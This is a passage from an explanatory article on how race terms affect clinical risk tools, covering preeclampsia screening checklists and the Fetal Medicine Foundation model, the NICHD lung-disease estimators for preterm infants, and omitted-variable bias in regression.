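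*Estimated Prevalence of Risk Factors for Preeclampsia Among Individuals Giving Birth* describes the checklist's 2021 wording as telling clinicians to consider aspirin for a woman with a single moderate risk factor, which meant that being Black was enough for aspirin to be considered. The Task Force corrected inconsistencies in the document in April 2026, and the threshold is now two moderate factors. The corrected table is still untidy, because it lists "combinations of multiple moderate-risk factors" among the high-risk factors, for which it recommends aspirin outright, but the next row says only that women with two or more moderate factors may benefit.

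Britain's official checklist for preeclampsia risk does not include race. *Hypertension in pregnancy* (2019), from NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the National Health Service, recommends aspirin for women with one high-risk factor or two moderate ones, as the American list does. Its moderate factors are a first pregnancy, an age of 40 or over, at least ten years since the last pregnancy, a body mass index of 35 or more, a family history of preeclampsia, and carrying twins or more. NICE last reviewed the guideline in April 2023, when it updated its advice on a blood test for suspected preeclampsia.

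*Ethnic disparities in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* (Conti-Ramsden, de Marvao and Chappell, 2025) compares five sets of guidelines, of which only the American set, from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, includes race on its checklist. The Canadian, Australasian and international societies leave ethnicity off their own checklists but conditionally endorse the Fetal Medicine Foundation's prediction model, which includes it.

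### How the American checklist sorts women

A study enrolled 5,684 pregnant women between 2020 and 2023, at 11 US centers and by direct recruitment. It sorted them into the Task Force's categories and then recorded who developed preeclampsia. About a fifth of the women were Black.

| Checklist category | Share of women | Developed preeclampsia | Advised to take aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 11.2% | 3.0% | 14% |
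| Moderate risk | 70.3% | 10.5% | 24% with one factor, 50% with two or more |
| High risk | 18.5% | 23.5% | 82% |

The checklist put 89% of the women at increased risk, so it does little to help clinicians decide whom to treat. The researchers concluded that moderate factors alone have little or no value for estimating risk. That seems too harsh, because women in the moderate category developed preeclampsia three and a half times as often as those in the low category. The moderate category's weakness is that it includes so many women. Preeclampsia was also more common in this study than in the United States overall, affecting 12.1% of pregnancies compared with about 4%, so the study's rates may not apply to an ordinary clinic.

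Among women in the study with two or more moderate factors and no high-risk factor, Black women had 0.95 times the risk of the others (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.14). Being Black counts as a moderate factor, so a Black woman needs only one other factor to enter this group, while a White woman needs two. The ratio near 1 therefore suggests that being Black plus one other factor carried about as much risk as two other factors, which is what a checklist that weights them equally assumes. It does not show that race adds no information, which could be tested only by comparing Black and White women who have the same other factors.

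Mirvie, a company that develops blood tests to predict pregnancy complications, funded the study, and several authors reported being employees and shareholders, according to Mass General Brigham, the lead researcher's hospital system. Mirvie stands to gain if doctors lose confidence in checklists. That interest doesn't cast doubt on the counts in the table, but it is a reason to check the conclusion against them.

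### The competing-risks model

The Fetal Medicine Foundation's model estimates a probability instead of counting risk factors. It assumes that every woman would eventually develop preeclampsia if her pregnancy continued indefinitely. Most women give birth for other reasons before that happens, so a woman's risk depends on how early she would develop preeclampsia.

The model gives each woman a normal distribution, or bell curve, for the week in which she would deliver with preeclampsia. For a low-risk woman, the curve is centered well beyond 40 weeks, and only its left tail falls within a real pregnancy. Risk factors shift the curve to the left, so that more of the tail falls before any given week. *Competing risks model in screening for preeclampsia by maternal characteristics* (Wright, Syngelaki and colleagues, 2015), which used data from 120,492 pregnancies, found that these factors included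 older age, higher weight, chronic hypertension, diabetes, earlier preeclampsia, and Afro-Caribbean or South Asian origin. Greater height and an earlier pregnancy without preeclampsia shifted the curve to the right.

The published equation puts the mean at 54.36 weeks for a White woman in her first pregnancy who is no older than 35, of average height and weight, and has none of the listed conditions. The standard deviation is 6.88 weeks. Afro-Caribbean origin moves the mean 2.68 weeks earlier, to 51.68. The risk of delivering with preeclampsia before 37 weeks is the area under the curve to the left of 37:

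risk before 37 weeks = Φ((37 − mean) / 6.88)

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. For the White woman the value is (37 − 54.36) / 6.88 = −2.52, and the risk is 0.58%, or about 1 in 172. For a Black woman with the same other inputs it is (37 − 51.68) / 6.88 = −2.13, and the risk is 1.64%, or 1 in 61. The shift of less than three weeks nearly triples the risk because both values are in the tail of the distribution. For a woman whose history already puts her mean at 45 weeks, the same shift raises the risk from 12% to 22%. That is less than double, but it is an increase of 10 percentage points, compared with about 1 in the first example.

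The cut-off for calling a woman high-risk varies. *Performance of Fetal Medicine Foundation Software for Pre-Eclampsia Prediction Upon Marker Customization* (Rezende, Cunha and colleagues, 2019) used 1 in 57, or 1.75%, for preeclampsia before 37 weeks. When risk is calculated from maternal characteristics alone, the race term would classify a Black woman as high-risk at that cut-off if her risk would otherwise be between about 0.63% and 1.75%.

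The software also has a "mixed" option, but Rezende and colleagues note that only Black and South Asian origin add to the risk. A woman with one Black and one White parent therefore starts from a risk of 0.58% if she is recorded as mixed and 1.64% if she is recorded as Black.

### Updating the risk with markers

The figures so far are prior risks, estimated before any measurement. At 11 to 13 weeks, staff take the woman's blood pressure, use ultrasound to measure resistance to blood flow in the arteries that supply the uterus, and test her blood for placental growth factor (PlGF), a protein from the placenta that tends to be low before preeclampsia. The model uses Bayes' theorem to combine these results with the prior, giving more weight to the weeks of delivery that would make such results likely.

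Race changes the screening result mostly when the markers are ambiguous. In a simplified example, both women have marker results that are twice as common among women who develop preterm preeclampsia as among those who don't. Their prior odds double, so the White woman's risk rises from 0.58% to 1.2% and the Black woman's from 1.64% to 3.2%. Only the Black woman's risk exceeds the cutoff of 1 in 57 (about 1.8%). If the results were four times as common, both women's risks would exceed it, and if the results were clearly reassuring, neither would.

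The model also uses race to adjust the marker measurements. It divides the concentration of PlGF by the median expected for a woman with the same characteristics, including race, to give a multiple of the median. Conti-Ramsden and colleagues cite a British study of 29,000 pregnancies in which Black, South Asian, East Asian and mixed-ethnicity women all had higher average PlGF than White women late in pregnancy. They also cite a study from Accra, Ghana, where levels were well above the reference values for White populations. The cause of these differences is unknown.

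Suppose a hypothetical median of 40 units for White women and 50 for Black women. A Black woman's reading of 40 is 0.8 times the median for Black women, which is a mild warning sign. The same reading is 1.0 times the median for White women, which is not a warning sign.

Deleting only the 2.68-week shift would leave a model that still uses race. Deleting the PlGF adjustment as well would lower Black women's estimates twice, once through the prior and once because their PlGF would look more reassuring than it should. In the British study, using the same PlGF cut-off for everyone put Black women at a diagnostic disadvantage. Conti-Ramsden and colleagues are more cautious about how much the difference matters for testing in practice. They also want research into what ethnicity stands for when it predicts PlGF, because the adjustment, like the race term, has the weakness of applying a group average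 to an individual.

### Detection and false alarms by ethnicity

A screening test's detection rate is the share of preeclampsia cases that it flags in advance, and its screen-positive rate is the share of all women screened whom it flags. A test can detect every case by flagging everyone, so neither rate means much without the other.

In *Optimising personalised pre-eclampsia screening in an ethnically-diverse population*, Arechvo, Syngelaki and colleagues compared the competing-risks model with NICE's checklist in 61,174 pregnancies, including 493 with preterm preeclampsia. With its cut-off set to flag 11.2% of women, the same share as NICE's checklist, the model detected 88.0% of cases among Black women and 66.4% among White women, almost twice the checklist's rates. The gain over the checklist was 14.7 percentage points larger for Black women. This implies that the checklist, which has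 no race item, had a detection rate about 7 points higher among Black women than among White women, presumably because Black women more often had the conditions it lists.

The researchers also tested a NICE checklist with Black ethnicity added as a moderate factor, much as in the American list. *Preeclampsia screening taking into account ethnicity and socioeconomic status* (2025) added both Black ethnicity and living in the most deprived 40% of neighborhoods. Neither version is official guidance. In the table, the first two rows cover Black women and the next two cover all women.

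| Women and time of screening | Modified NICE: detected | Modified NICE: flagged | Competing-risks model: detected | Competing-risks model: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, 11–13 weeks | 85.2% | 59.6% | 89.6% | 27.7% |
| Black women, 35–36 weeks | 85.0% | 59.1% | 74.8% | 17.6% |
| All women, 11–13 weeks | 67.4% | 40.1% | 67.7% | 7.4% |
| All women, 35–36 weeks | 61.5% | 37.4% | 70.5% | 10.9% |

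Adding race to a checklist detects most cases among Black women, but it flags three in five Black women. Used early in pregnancy, the model detects as many of these cases while flagging fewer than half as many Black women. Among 10,000 women of all groups screened at 11 to 13 weeks, about 82 would develop preterm preeclampsia. The modified checklist would flag 4,010 women, including 55 of the 82, and the model would flag 740, including 56. For each case detected, 73 women would be offered aspirin under the checklist and 13 under the model.

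The model flagged 27.7% of Black women, compared with 11.2% of women overall. If about one woman in six was Black, as in most of this population, it flagged roughly 8% of everyone else. More Black women receive a false alarm, and more White women have preeclampsia that the test missed. Any single cut-off tends to produce this pattern when one group has a higher risk than another.

Most of the model's advantage over NICE comes from its markers (blood pressure, ultrasound and PlGF) rather than from the race term. In the 2015 study, which used maternal characteristics without markers, the formula detected 48% of preeclampsia before 37 weeks and NICE detected 40%, with each flagging 11% of women. With the markers added, the model detected about 75% while flagging 10%, according to Wright, Tan and colleagues in *Predictive performance of the competing risk model in screening for preeclampsia*.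 The 8-point gain without markers came from race together with the formula's other differences from a checklist, such as using a woman's exact weight where NICE only considers whether she is above a limit.

The 2025 comparison has the same limitation. It compares a checklist that includes race and deprivation but no markers with a model that includes race and markers but not deprivation. Minopoli (2024) confirms that the Foundation's test includes ethnicity and omits deprivation. A comparison of the full model with and without race is missing.

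### No published refit without race

No published study appears to have refitted the competing-risks model without race and measured the result in each group, as the MFMU Network's researchers did when they built a new equation for the VBAC calculator. Conti-Ramsden and colleagues write that nobody has formally investigated how including ethnicity in the guidelines affects care or outcomes. A British trial called STARshiP is comparing the effects of NICE's checklist and the Foundation's model on preterm birth, but the two differ in so many ways that the trial can't isolate the effect of including race. In *A Comprehensive and Bias-Free Machine Learning Approach for Risk Prediction of Preeclampsia*, Lin, Mallia and colleagues (2023) built new models for first-time mothers, so their work doesn't show how the competing-risks model would perform without race.

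Rezende and colleagues studied 1,531 pregnancies at a university hospital in Rio de Janeiro. They entered 296 Black women into the screening software a second time as White, changing nothing else. The share of all women classed as high-risk fell from 14.3% to 11.9%. For preterm preeclampsia, the false-positive rate fell from 13.9% to 11.5%, which was statistically significant, and the detection rate fell from 46% to 38%, which was not. The researchers concluded that classifying Brazilian women as Black increases false positives, and that removing the effect of ethnicity does not improve detection.

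The recoding reduced detection of preterm preeclampsia from 46% to 38%, or from 12 to 10 of the 26 women who developed it. Only Black women's scores had changed, so both newly missed women were among the six Black women who developed the condition. In exchange, there were about 35 fewer false alarms. Many clinicians would refuse that trade, given how little harm aspirin seems to do, but two women are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

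The study gives better evidence that a coefficient from London may not suit Rio. The Foundation reports that preterm preeclampsia is more than three times as common in Black women as in White women. In Rio it affected 2.0% of Black women and 1.6% of other women, although with six cases the true ratio could be much higher or lower. The Brazilian women described their own skin color, which is a poor guide to ancestry in that population, while the software's "Black" category means African, Caribbean or African American.

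Recoding race in an existing model also differs from refitting the model without it. A refitted model would give more weight to inputs correlated with race, such as chronic hypertension and body weight, which would recover part of what the race term contributed. The Rio result therefore probably overstates what Black women would lose under a properly rebuilt model.

### Who would gain and who would lose

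If the Task Force struck race from its checklist, the advice for White women would stay the same, because each woman's factors are counted separately. The change would affect only Black women with one other moderate factor, who would drop to one factor and lose the prompt for aspirin. Those who wouldn't have developed preeclampsia would avoid months of unnecessary tablets, and the rest would lose some protection.

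Lower income would remain on the list, but as a substitute for race it would miss many of the same women, even though it measures disadvantage directly. Conti-Ramsden and colleagues report that higher income and education protect White women in the United States from preeclampsia but do not reduce the risk as much for Black women. A well-paid Black lawyer in her first pregnancy would have only one factor on the revised list, even though her income may not have lowered her risk.

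Refitting the competing-risks model without race would change the estimates for everyone. *Modelling lowering of raised blood pressure in pregnancy to reduce pre-eclampsia* (Wright, Syngelaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.3% of women were Black in the English hospitals that supplied most of the model's data. If no other input compensated for the missing race term, the model would give the Black woman and the White woman in the example above the same prior risk, a weighted average of about 0.76%. This is 1.3 times the White woman's original estimate and less than half of the Black woman's. At a fixed cut-off, more White women and fewer Black women would qualify for aspirin, and screening would detect more of the cases among White women and fewer of those among Black women. The markers would reduce the effect, provided that the model still adjusted PlGF for race.

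The best argument that removing race could harm Black women comes from a hospital that switched from NICE's checklist to the Foundation's screening. Under the checklist, which doesn't use race, perinatal deaths were three times as common among non-White as among White women. *Reducing health inequality in Black, Asian and other minority ethnic pregnant women* reports that deaths among non-White women fell by 60% after the change, equivalent to 21 fewer deaths in 4,349 pregnancies. That would mean a fall from about 8 deaths per 1,000 to about 3. The gap between non-White and White women was wider under the checklist than under the new screening. But a comparison of two periods can't exclude the effect of other improvements in care, and the new program introduced the markers along with the race term, so the result supports the program as a whole.

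Critics of the race term also have a practical case. According to Rezende and colleagues, a high-risk label can bring frequent examinations, rigid protocols, stress and expense, as well as aspirin. A checklist that labels 60% of Black women high-risk also encourages clinicians to see preeclampsia as inherent to Black women's bodies, even with a footnote about social causes. Conti-Ramsden and colleagues make a similar objection to ethnic categories in prediction tools generally, and add that relying on them can obscure social and environmental causes.

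Either way, the effect of the race term depends on whether a flagged woman takes aspirin. In the English cohort, 2.2% of women took it, although checklists of this kind identify about 10% as at increased risk. In the American study, half of the women with two or more moderate risk factors received no recommendation to take it. Conti-Ramsden and colleagues describe a study of 872 people in which clinicians prescribed aspirin to Black women as often as to White women, but Black women were less likely to report taking it. Closing these gaps could prevent more preeclampsia than keeping or deleting the race term.

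Some researchers would avoid the question by offering aspirin to every pregnant woman. The American checklist already comes close to that, since 89% of the women in the recent study were at increased risk by its criteria. Universal aspirin would make the checklist's race item pointless. Race would still matter in the competing-risks model, because hospitals can also use the model's estimate at 35 to 36 weeks to decide whose birth to bring forward, and nobody proposes doing that for every woman.

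## Race in predicting lung disease of preterm infants

Doctors can offer aspirin generously because it seldom does harm, but neonatologists have less room for error with the steroids they give to very preterm infants with damaged lungs. These drugs appear to help infants at high risk of lasting lung disease and to harm those at low risk, so overestimating or underestimating an infant's risk can lead to harm.

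Bronchopulmonary dysplasia (BPD) develops when ventilators, extra oxygen and inflammation injure a preterm infant's lungs before they have finished forming. Some infants still need help with breathing months later. Doctors diagnose BPD at 36 weeks of postmenstrual age (the length of the pregnancy plus the time since birth).

### Steroids and the treatment threshold

Dexamethasone, the steroid doctors most often use for this purpose, reduces inflammation and helps infants come off the ventilator, but it can also cause cerebral palsy. A hospital guideline, *Systemic Postnatal Steroids for CLD* (2020), summarizes a meta-analysis by Doyle and colleagues that compared trials by how common BPD was among untreated infants. Steroids reduced the risk of death or cerebral palsy in trials where more than 65% of untreated infants developed BPD, and increased it where fewer than 35% did.

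Those two figures are far apart, and they describe whole trial groups, so applying them to one infant's estimate is an extrapolation. Hospitals have therefore settled on different thresholds. Neonatology Solutions' *NICHD BPD Calculator for Steroid Use* (2020), a protocol for infants born before 28 weeks, uses a 40% combined risk of death or severe BPD at 21 days of age. *Racial disparities in calculated risk for bronchopulmonary dysplasia* (Vesoulis, McPherson and Whitehead, 2020) uses a 60% risk of moderate or severe BPD and leaves out death. That difference matters a great deal for the race term.

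### The 2011 estimator

Both thresholds rely on an online calculator from the Neonatal Research Network, a group of hospitals funded by the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). Laughon, Langer and colleagues built it from the records of 3,629 infants born at 23 to 30 weeks and admitted to 17 centers between 2000 and 2004, and described it in *Prediction of Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia by Postnatal Age in Extremely Premature Infants*. The user enters gestational age, birth weight, sex, race or ethnicity, the type of breathing support and the percentage of oxygen in the air the infant breathes. The study recorded race as the mother reported it.

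The calculator gives the probabilities of five outcomes, which add up to 100%: death, severe BPD, moderate BPD, mild BPD and no BPD. Infants with mild BPD needed extra oxygen for at least 28 days but no longer need it at 36 weeks. Those with moderate BPD still need it at 36 weeks, at a concentration below 30%. Those with severe BPD need 30% oxygen or more, or a machine that pushes air into their lungs.

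These grades depend partly on the treatment staff choose to give, much as whether a labor counts as failed depends partly on when staff operate. The sensors that guide oxygen treatment can also read too high on darker skin. The researchers limited the problem by testing whether infants needed the oxygen.

There are separate formulas for days 1, 3, 7, 14, 21 and 28 after birth. In a version for five outcomes, the AUC rose from 0.793 on day 1 to 0.854 on day 28. When the researchers added the inputs one at a time, race raised the AUC by only 0.002 on day 28, by 0.001 on day 1 and by nothing measurable on the other days. Adding the hospital where the infant was treated raised it more, by about 1%, but they left the hospital out because a calculator for general use can't include it.

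Breathing support and gestational age mostly determine how infants are ranked by risk, so race could have little effect on the AUC and still change an individual infant's estimate substantially, as in the VBAC calculator.

### How deaths lower the risk of BPD

An infant who dies before 36 weeks of postmenstrual age can't be diagnosed with bronchopulmonary dysplasia (BPD) at that age. Death and BPD are therefore competing outcomes, and a group of infants with more deaths can have a lower risk of BPD even if their lungs are no healthier.

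The numbers in this example are invented. Two groups of 100 infants have equally damaged lungs, and every infant who dies would otherwise have had BPD.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Infants who would have BPD at 36 weeks if they lived | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, infants who die first | 10 | 20 |
| Infants diagnosed with BPD | 40 | 30 |
| Infants who die or have BPD | 50 | 50 |

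A calculator fitted to these records would give an infant in group A a 40% risk of BPD and an otherwise identical infant in group B a 30% risk. With a treatment threshold of 35%, only the infant in group A would get steroids, although group B has twice as many deaths.

Excluding the infants who died doesn't solve the problem. Among survivors, the BPD rate is 40 out of 90 in group A (44%) and 30 out of 80 in group B (38%), because more of the sick infants in group B died. Counting death and BPD together does solve it here, because the combined rate is 50% in both groups. But the right correction depends on which infants die. If deaths had been unrelated to the state of the infants' lungs, the BPD rate among survivors would have been 50% in both groups, and the combined rate would have been higher in group B.

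### Changing only the race entry

Vesoulis and colleagues tested the 2011 calculator on 108 synthetic patients, all born at 24 weeks and seven days old. The patients covered every combination of three racial or ethnic groups, two sexes, two types of ventilator and nine oxygen levels, so each Black infant had a White counterpart with otherwise identical data. The Black infants consistently had a lower predicted risk of moderate or severe BPD and a higher predicted risk of death. The researchers attribute the lower BPD risk to the higher risk of death, and suggest using a different threshold or a measure that takes death into account.

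Patel, Ellefson and Paul did the same with the records of real patients in *Racial Disparities Among Predicted Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Risk Outcomes in Premature Infants* (2023). They studied 154 Black and 119 White infants born before 30 weeks at a hospital in Delaware, and entered each infant's data twice, once with the recorded race and once with the other. The table shows the average estimates on day 28.

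| Infants | Entered as | Death | Moderate BPD | Severe BPD | Moderate or severe BPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 3.7% | 19.3% | 11.5% | 30.8% |
| Black | White | 1.6% | 24.7% | 14.2% | 38.9% |
| White | White | 2.1% | 26.5% | 15.9% | 42.4% |
| White | Black | 5.0% | 20.7% | 12.9% | 33.6% |

Entering a Black infant as Black instead of White lowered the estimated risk of moderate or severe bronchopulmonary dysplasia (BPD) by an average of 8.1 percentage points and more than doubled the estimated risk of death.

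Deaths after day 28 can't account for most of that difference. Each extra death removes at most one case of BPD, and the race entry added only 2.1 points to the risk of death, so at least 6 of the 8.1 points must come from the model predicting less BPD among Black infants who survive. On day 14, when the risk of death was higher, deaths could explain up to half of the difference by the same arithmetic. They could explain more for the synthetic patients, who were younger and sicker.

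Earlier deaths may also contribute to the race term, because the day-28 formula was fitted only to infants who survived to day 28. If more of the sickest Black infants had already died, the survivors would have been healthier than expected from their charts. Laughon and colleagues report the share of Black infants in each outcome group, which allows a rough check that includes deaths from 12 hours after birth. About 14.6% of the Black infants in their cohort died and 29.6% had moderate or severe BPD, compared with 11.8% and 34.7% of the others. Even if every infant who died would otherwise have had moderate or severe BPD, the combined rates would be 44.2% and 46.5%, leaving just under half of the gap. These rates aren't adjusted for birth weight or gestational age, so they don't show how much of the race term was due to deaths.

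### Who would qualify for steroids

Patel and colleagues then asked which infants would have received steroids if doctors had followed the calculator. On day 28, with a threshold of 40% for moderate or severe BPD, 51.3% of White infants and 35.7% of Black infants would have qualified. With a threshold of 50%, the figures were 42.9% and 29.9%. On day 14, the gap was similar at the lower threshold but smaller and not statistically significant at the higher one.

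The race term produced most, but probably not all, of this gap. When the Black infants were entered as White, their average estimate was still 3.5 points lower than the White infants' average, so their other inputs were slightly more favorable. The paper doesn't report how many Black infants would have qualified if entered as White, a number that would have isolated the effect of race on eligibility.

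The result is very different if the threshold counts deaths. In the table above, Black infants' combined risk of death or severe BPD averages 15.2% when they are entered as Black and 15.8% when entered as White. For White infants, the two figures are 17.9% and 18.0%. Under a rule like the one in the Neonatology Solutions protocol, the lower risk of severe BPD and the higher risk of death almost cancel out on average. If the rule also counts moderate BPD, a gap of 6 percentage points remains for Black infants. Hospitals using the same calculator could have treated Black infants very differently depending on which of its outputs they added.

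Some preterm infants die of infections or bowel disease, which steroids for the lungs won't prevent. A measure that combines death with lung disease still makes those infants look like good candidates for treatment.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the calculator overestimates the risk of death for Black infants and underestimates their risk of BPD, but their results don't support this. They show that changing the race entry changes the estimate, but only comparing the estimates with the infants' actual outcomes could show which was more accurate. They excluded infants who died, so they could not check the predicted deaths, and they don't report how many infants developed BPD.

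The study also did not find unequal treatment. Doctors at the hospital, who did not routinely use the calculator, gave steroids to 18.2% of the Black infants and 21.8% of the White infants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The risk was to infants at hospitals that enforced a threshold for giving steroids based on the calculator's estimate. It is also unclear what an infant would lose if the race entry lowered an estimate from 45% to 37%, because the trials don't clearly show whether steroids help at either level.

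### Infants without a category

The 2011 calculator offered three choices for race and ethnicity: White, Black and Hispanic. A doctor treating an Asian infant had to pick one of them or go without an estimate. Unlike the old VBAC equation, the calculator had no default, so two doctors could get different estimates for the same infant.

In *Developing a machine learning-based tool to extend the usability of the NICHD BPD estimator*, Patel, Sandhu and Chou (2022) entered each Asian infant at two Californian hospitals into the estimator as White, then as Black, then as Hispanic, to avoid choosing a single category. They then entered the 15 resulting probabilities into a machine-learning model that predicted whether the infant would still need breathing support at 36, 37 or 40 weeks. The AUC was 0.934 at 36 weeks and 0.757 at 40 weeks.

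Those figures are probably too high. The study had only 29 infants, whose data on different days made up 168 records. The researchers treated these records as independent and split them at random, so the same infant could appear in both the training set and the test set. The three entries also give no more information about the infant than one would. In a regression of this kind, changing the race multiplies the odds of each outcome by a fixed factor, so on any given day the Black and Hispanic results can be calculated from the White ones. The researchers warn against using their tool for clinical decisions.

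### The 2022 estimator

In *Online clinical tool to estimate risk of bronchopulmonary dysplasia*, Greenberg, McDonald and colleagues (2022) replaced the old formulas with new ones based on 9,181 infants born at 23 to 28 weeks and treated in the network between 2011 and 2017. *BPD calculator equations*, published by RTI, the research institute that manages the network's data, lists every coefficient, and none is for race, so an infant no longer needs a racial category to get an estimate. The equations don't show whether the researchers tested race and dropped it or left it out from the start. The day-1 estimate now also uses whether the mother received steroids before the birth, and the day-14 and day-28 estimates use whether the infant had surgery for a severe bowel disease.

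The model has a separate equation for each outcome except survival without BPD, which is the baseline. For a boy born at 25 weeks who weighed 700 grams, has had no bowel surgery and is on a conventional ventilator with 50% oxygen on day 14, the equations give 1.69 for grade 1 BPD, 1.59 for grade 2, 0.72 for grade 3 and 0.15 for death. Raising e to each of these powers gives 5.41, 4.92, 2.06 and 1.16, and the baseline counts as 1. Dividing each number by their total, 14.55, gives probabilities of 37% for grade 1 BPD, 34% for grade 2, 14% for grade 3, 8% for death and 7% for survival without BPD.

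Laughon and colleagues published the old calculator's result for a White boy with the same inputs. His estimated risk of moderate or severe BPD was 64% with the old calculator, compared with 48% for grade 2 or 3 BPD with the new one. With a threshold of 60%, he would have qualified for steroids under the old calculator but not the new one.

Much of the difference may come from a change in how bronchopulmonary dysplasia (BPD) is defined. An infant who needs pressurized air through a mask or nasal prongs at 36 weeks had severe BPD under the old definition but has grade 2 under the new one, which reserves grade 3 for infants on a ventilator. An infant on a small flow of oxygen through the nose moves from moderate BPD to grade 1. Kinkor, Schneider and colleagues (2024) compared the 2011 and 2022 National Institute of Child Health estimators in 159 infants at one hospital. By the old definition,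 68 died or had the most severe form of BPD, but by the new one only 21 did. A hospital that switched calculators but kept its old threshold for treatment would have changed its treatment policy for infants of every race.

The new version's AUC is lower, at 0.674 on day 1 and 0.741 on day 28. Removing race can't explain a drop of about 0.11, because race had contributed at most 0.002. A more likely reason is that the new cohort excludes infants born at 29 and 30 weeks, most of whom do well and are easy to rank. When Laughon and colleagues restricted their test to infants born at 23 to 27 weeks, the old model's day-1 AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.721.

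The two versions perform about equally well in direct comparison. Kinkor and colleagues found that both predicted well which infants would receive steroids, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.89. These AUCs measure agreement with the doctors, who may have been treating the wrong infants. Both versions predicted death or the most severe grade of BPD poorly, except for the 2022 version on day 28, which had an AUC of 0.773.

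Results from Canada were better. *Validation of the NICHD Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Outcome Estimator 2022* (Kanagaraj, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) tested the new version on 99 infants in British Columbia and found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 for death or moderate to severe BPD. But the calculator was better at ranking the infants by risk than at estimating how high their risk was. Of the 41 infants with an estimated BPD risk of 10% to 29% on day 28, 18 (44%) developed moderate or severe BPD. The hospital defines BPD differently from the calculator, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The paper also cites a study by Srivatsa and colleagues in which the calculator's estimates were too high.

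If Black infants still develop less BPD than White infants with the same inputs, a formula without race will tend to overestimate Black infants' risk, and some will receive steroids that do them more harm than good. If the old difference came from patterns of care or death that have since changed, removing the race term corrected an error. Checking calibration within each racial group would help distinguish these possibilities, but the Canadian study gives no results by race, and Patel and colleagues tested only the 2011 version.

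## Why a race coefficient absorbs causes the model leaves out

Race lowered Black women's estimated chance of vaginal birth in the old calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC), raises their estimated risk in preeclampsia screening, and lowered Black infants' estimated risk of lung disease. Each race coefficient reflects any difference in outcomes between the groups that the other inputs did not account for.

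### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that a person's risk depends on race and on one other cause, which the records leave out:

risk = a + b × (race) + c × (missing cause)

Race is 1 for people in one group and 0 for people in the other. The constant a is the risk for someone with zeros on both, b is the direct contribution of race, if it has one, and c is the amount by which the missing cause raises the risk. Without data on the missing cause, researchers can only estimate the difference in average risk between the groups. If the average level of the missing cause is m₁ in the first group and m₀ in the second, the average risks are a + b + c × m₁ and a + c × m₀. Subtracting one from the other gives:

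race coefficient = b + c × (m₁ − m₀)

Statisticians call this Cochran's formula, after work from 1938, and economists call it omitted-variable bias, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022). The coefficient equals b only if the missing cause has no effect or is equally common in both groups. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same sum.

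When the model has other inputs, m₁ − m₀ becomes the difference between people whose other inputs are the same. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes it as the imbalance left after adjustment. If women without insurance tend to start prenatal care late, a model that includes insurance already captures part of the effect of late care, so less of that effect ends up in the race coefficient. With several missing causes, the products add up and can cancel out, so a race coefficient of zero doesn't prove that race has no direct effect. The algebra is the same whether the missing cause is a gene variant or a clinic that is hard to reach.

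### An invented example: late prenatal care

In this invented example, late prenatal care raises the risk of an outcome from 6% to 16%, and race has no effect of its own. In group A, 60% of women start care late, compared with 20% in group B. The risk is therefore 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 6% = 12% in group A and 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 6% = 8% in group B. A model with race as its only input will predict a risk 1.5 times as high in group A as in group B. With b = 0, c = 10 percentage points and m₁ − m₀ = 0.4, the formula gives a race coefficient of 4 percentage points, which equals the difference in risk between the groups.

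| Invented example: 1,000 women in each group | True risk | Estimate from race alone |
|---|---|---|
| 600 women in group A with late care | 16% | 12% |
| 400 women in group A with early care | 6% | 12% |
| 200 women in group B with late care | 16% | 8% |
| 800 women in group B with early care | 6% | 8% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in each group, yet it gives every woman the wrong risk. A woman in group A who started care early gets an estimate of twice her true risk, and a woman in group B who started late gets half of hers. If doctors offered treatment to women with an estimated risk above 10%, they would treat all of group A, including 120 women who would otherwise have the outcome, and nobody in group B. A model that used late care instead of race would select fewer women (800) but include more who would otherwise have the outcome (128).

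If developers added an accurate record of late care to the race model, the race coefficient would fall to zero, but an inaccurate record would not remove it completely. Suppose the chart is wrong about the timing of care for one woman in five in each group. Among women whose charts list late care, the risk would be 14.6% in group A and 11.0% in group B, because a larger share of those entries would be mistakes in group B. Among women whose charts list early care, the risk would be 8.7% and 6.6%. These gaps of 3.6 and 2.1 percentage points would look like an effect of race that persists after adjustment. In a letter about a prostate cancer study, Kaufman, Millikan and colleagues (2000) warned that poorly measured social causes can create spurious race effects.

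Studies often measure social circumstances poorly. Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, point out that Americans from racial minorities have a fraction of the wealth of White Americans with the same income, so adjusting for income leaves much of the economic difference in place. Years of schooling don't measure the quality of the school. One large national health survey puts everyone who earns $75,000 or more in a single category. In a study of new mothers in California, the statistical significance of racial differences in maternal and infant outcomes depended on whether the researchers adjusted for income or education, and on how they categorized the measure they used.

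Researchers have nevertheless treated the difference that remains after adjustment as evidence of genetic differences. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues describe a disputed study of birth weight by Van den Oord and Rowe, who found that environmental factors explained the racial difference but still suggested that unmeasured genetic factors might be responsible. In the formula, that amounts to assuming the whole remainder is b, although any part of it could be c × (m₁ − m₀).

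### Logistic regression complicates the arithmetic

The formula is exact for differences in risk but only approximate for the log-odds that logistic regression uses. In the late-care example, the coefficient for late care is 1.09 on the log-odds scale. Multiplying it by 0.4 gives a race coefficient of 0.44, close to the true value of 0.45. The error can be larger when the outcome is common or the missing cause is strong.

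Logistic regression has a less obvious problem, called non-collapsibility. Adding a strong predictor changes the race coefficient even when that predictor is equally common in both groups. In another invented example, half the women in each of two groups have had an earlier vaginal birth.

| Invented example | First group: success | Second group: success | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier vaginal birth | 50.0% | 33.3% | 0.50 |
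| Earlier vaginal birth | 90.0% | 81.8% | 0.50 |
| All women | 70.0% | 57.6% | 0.58 |

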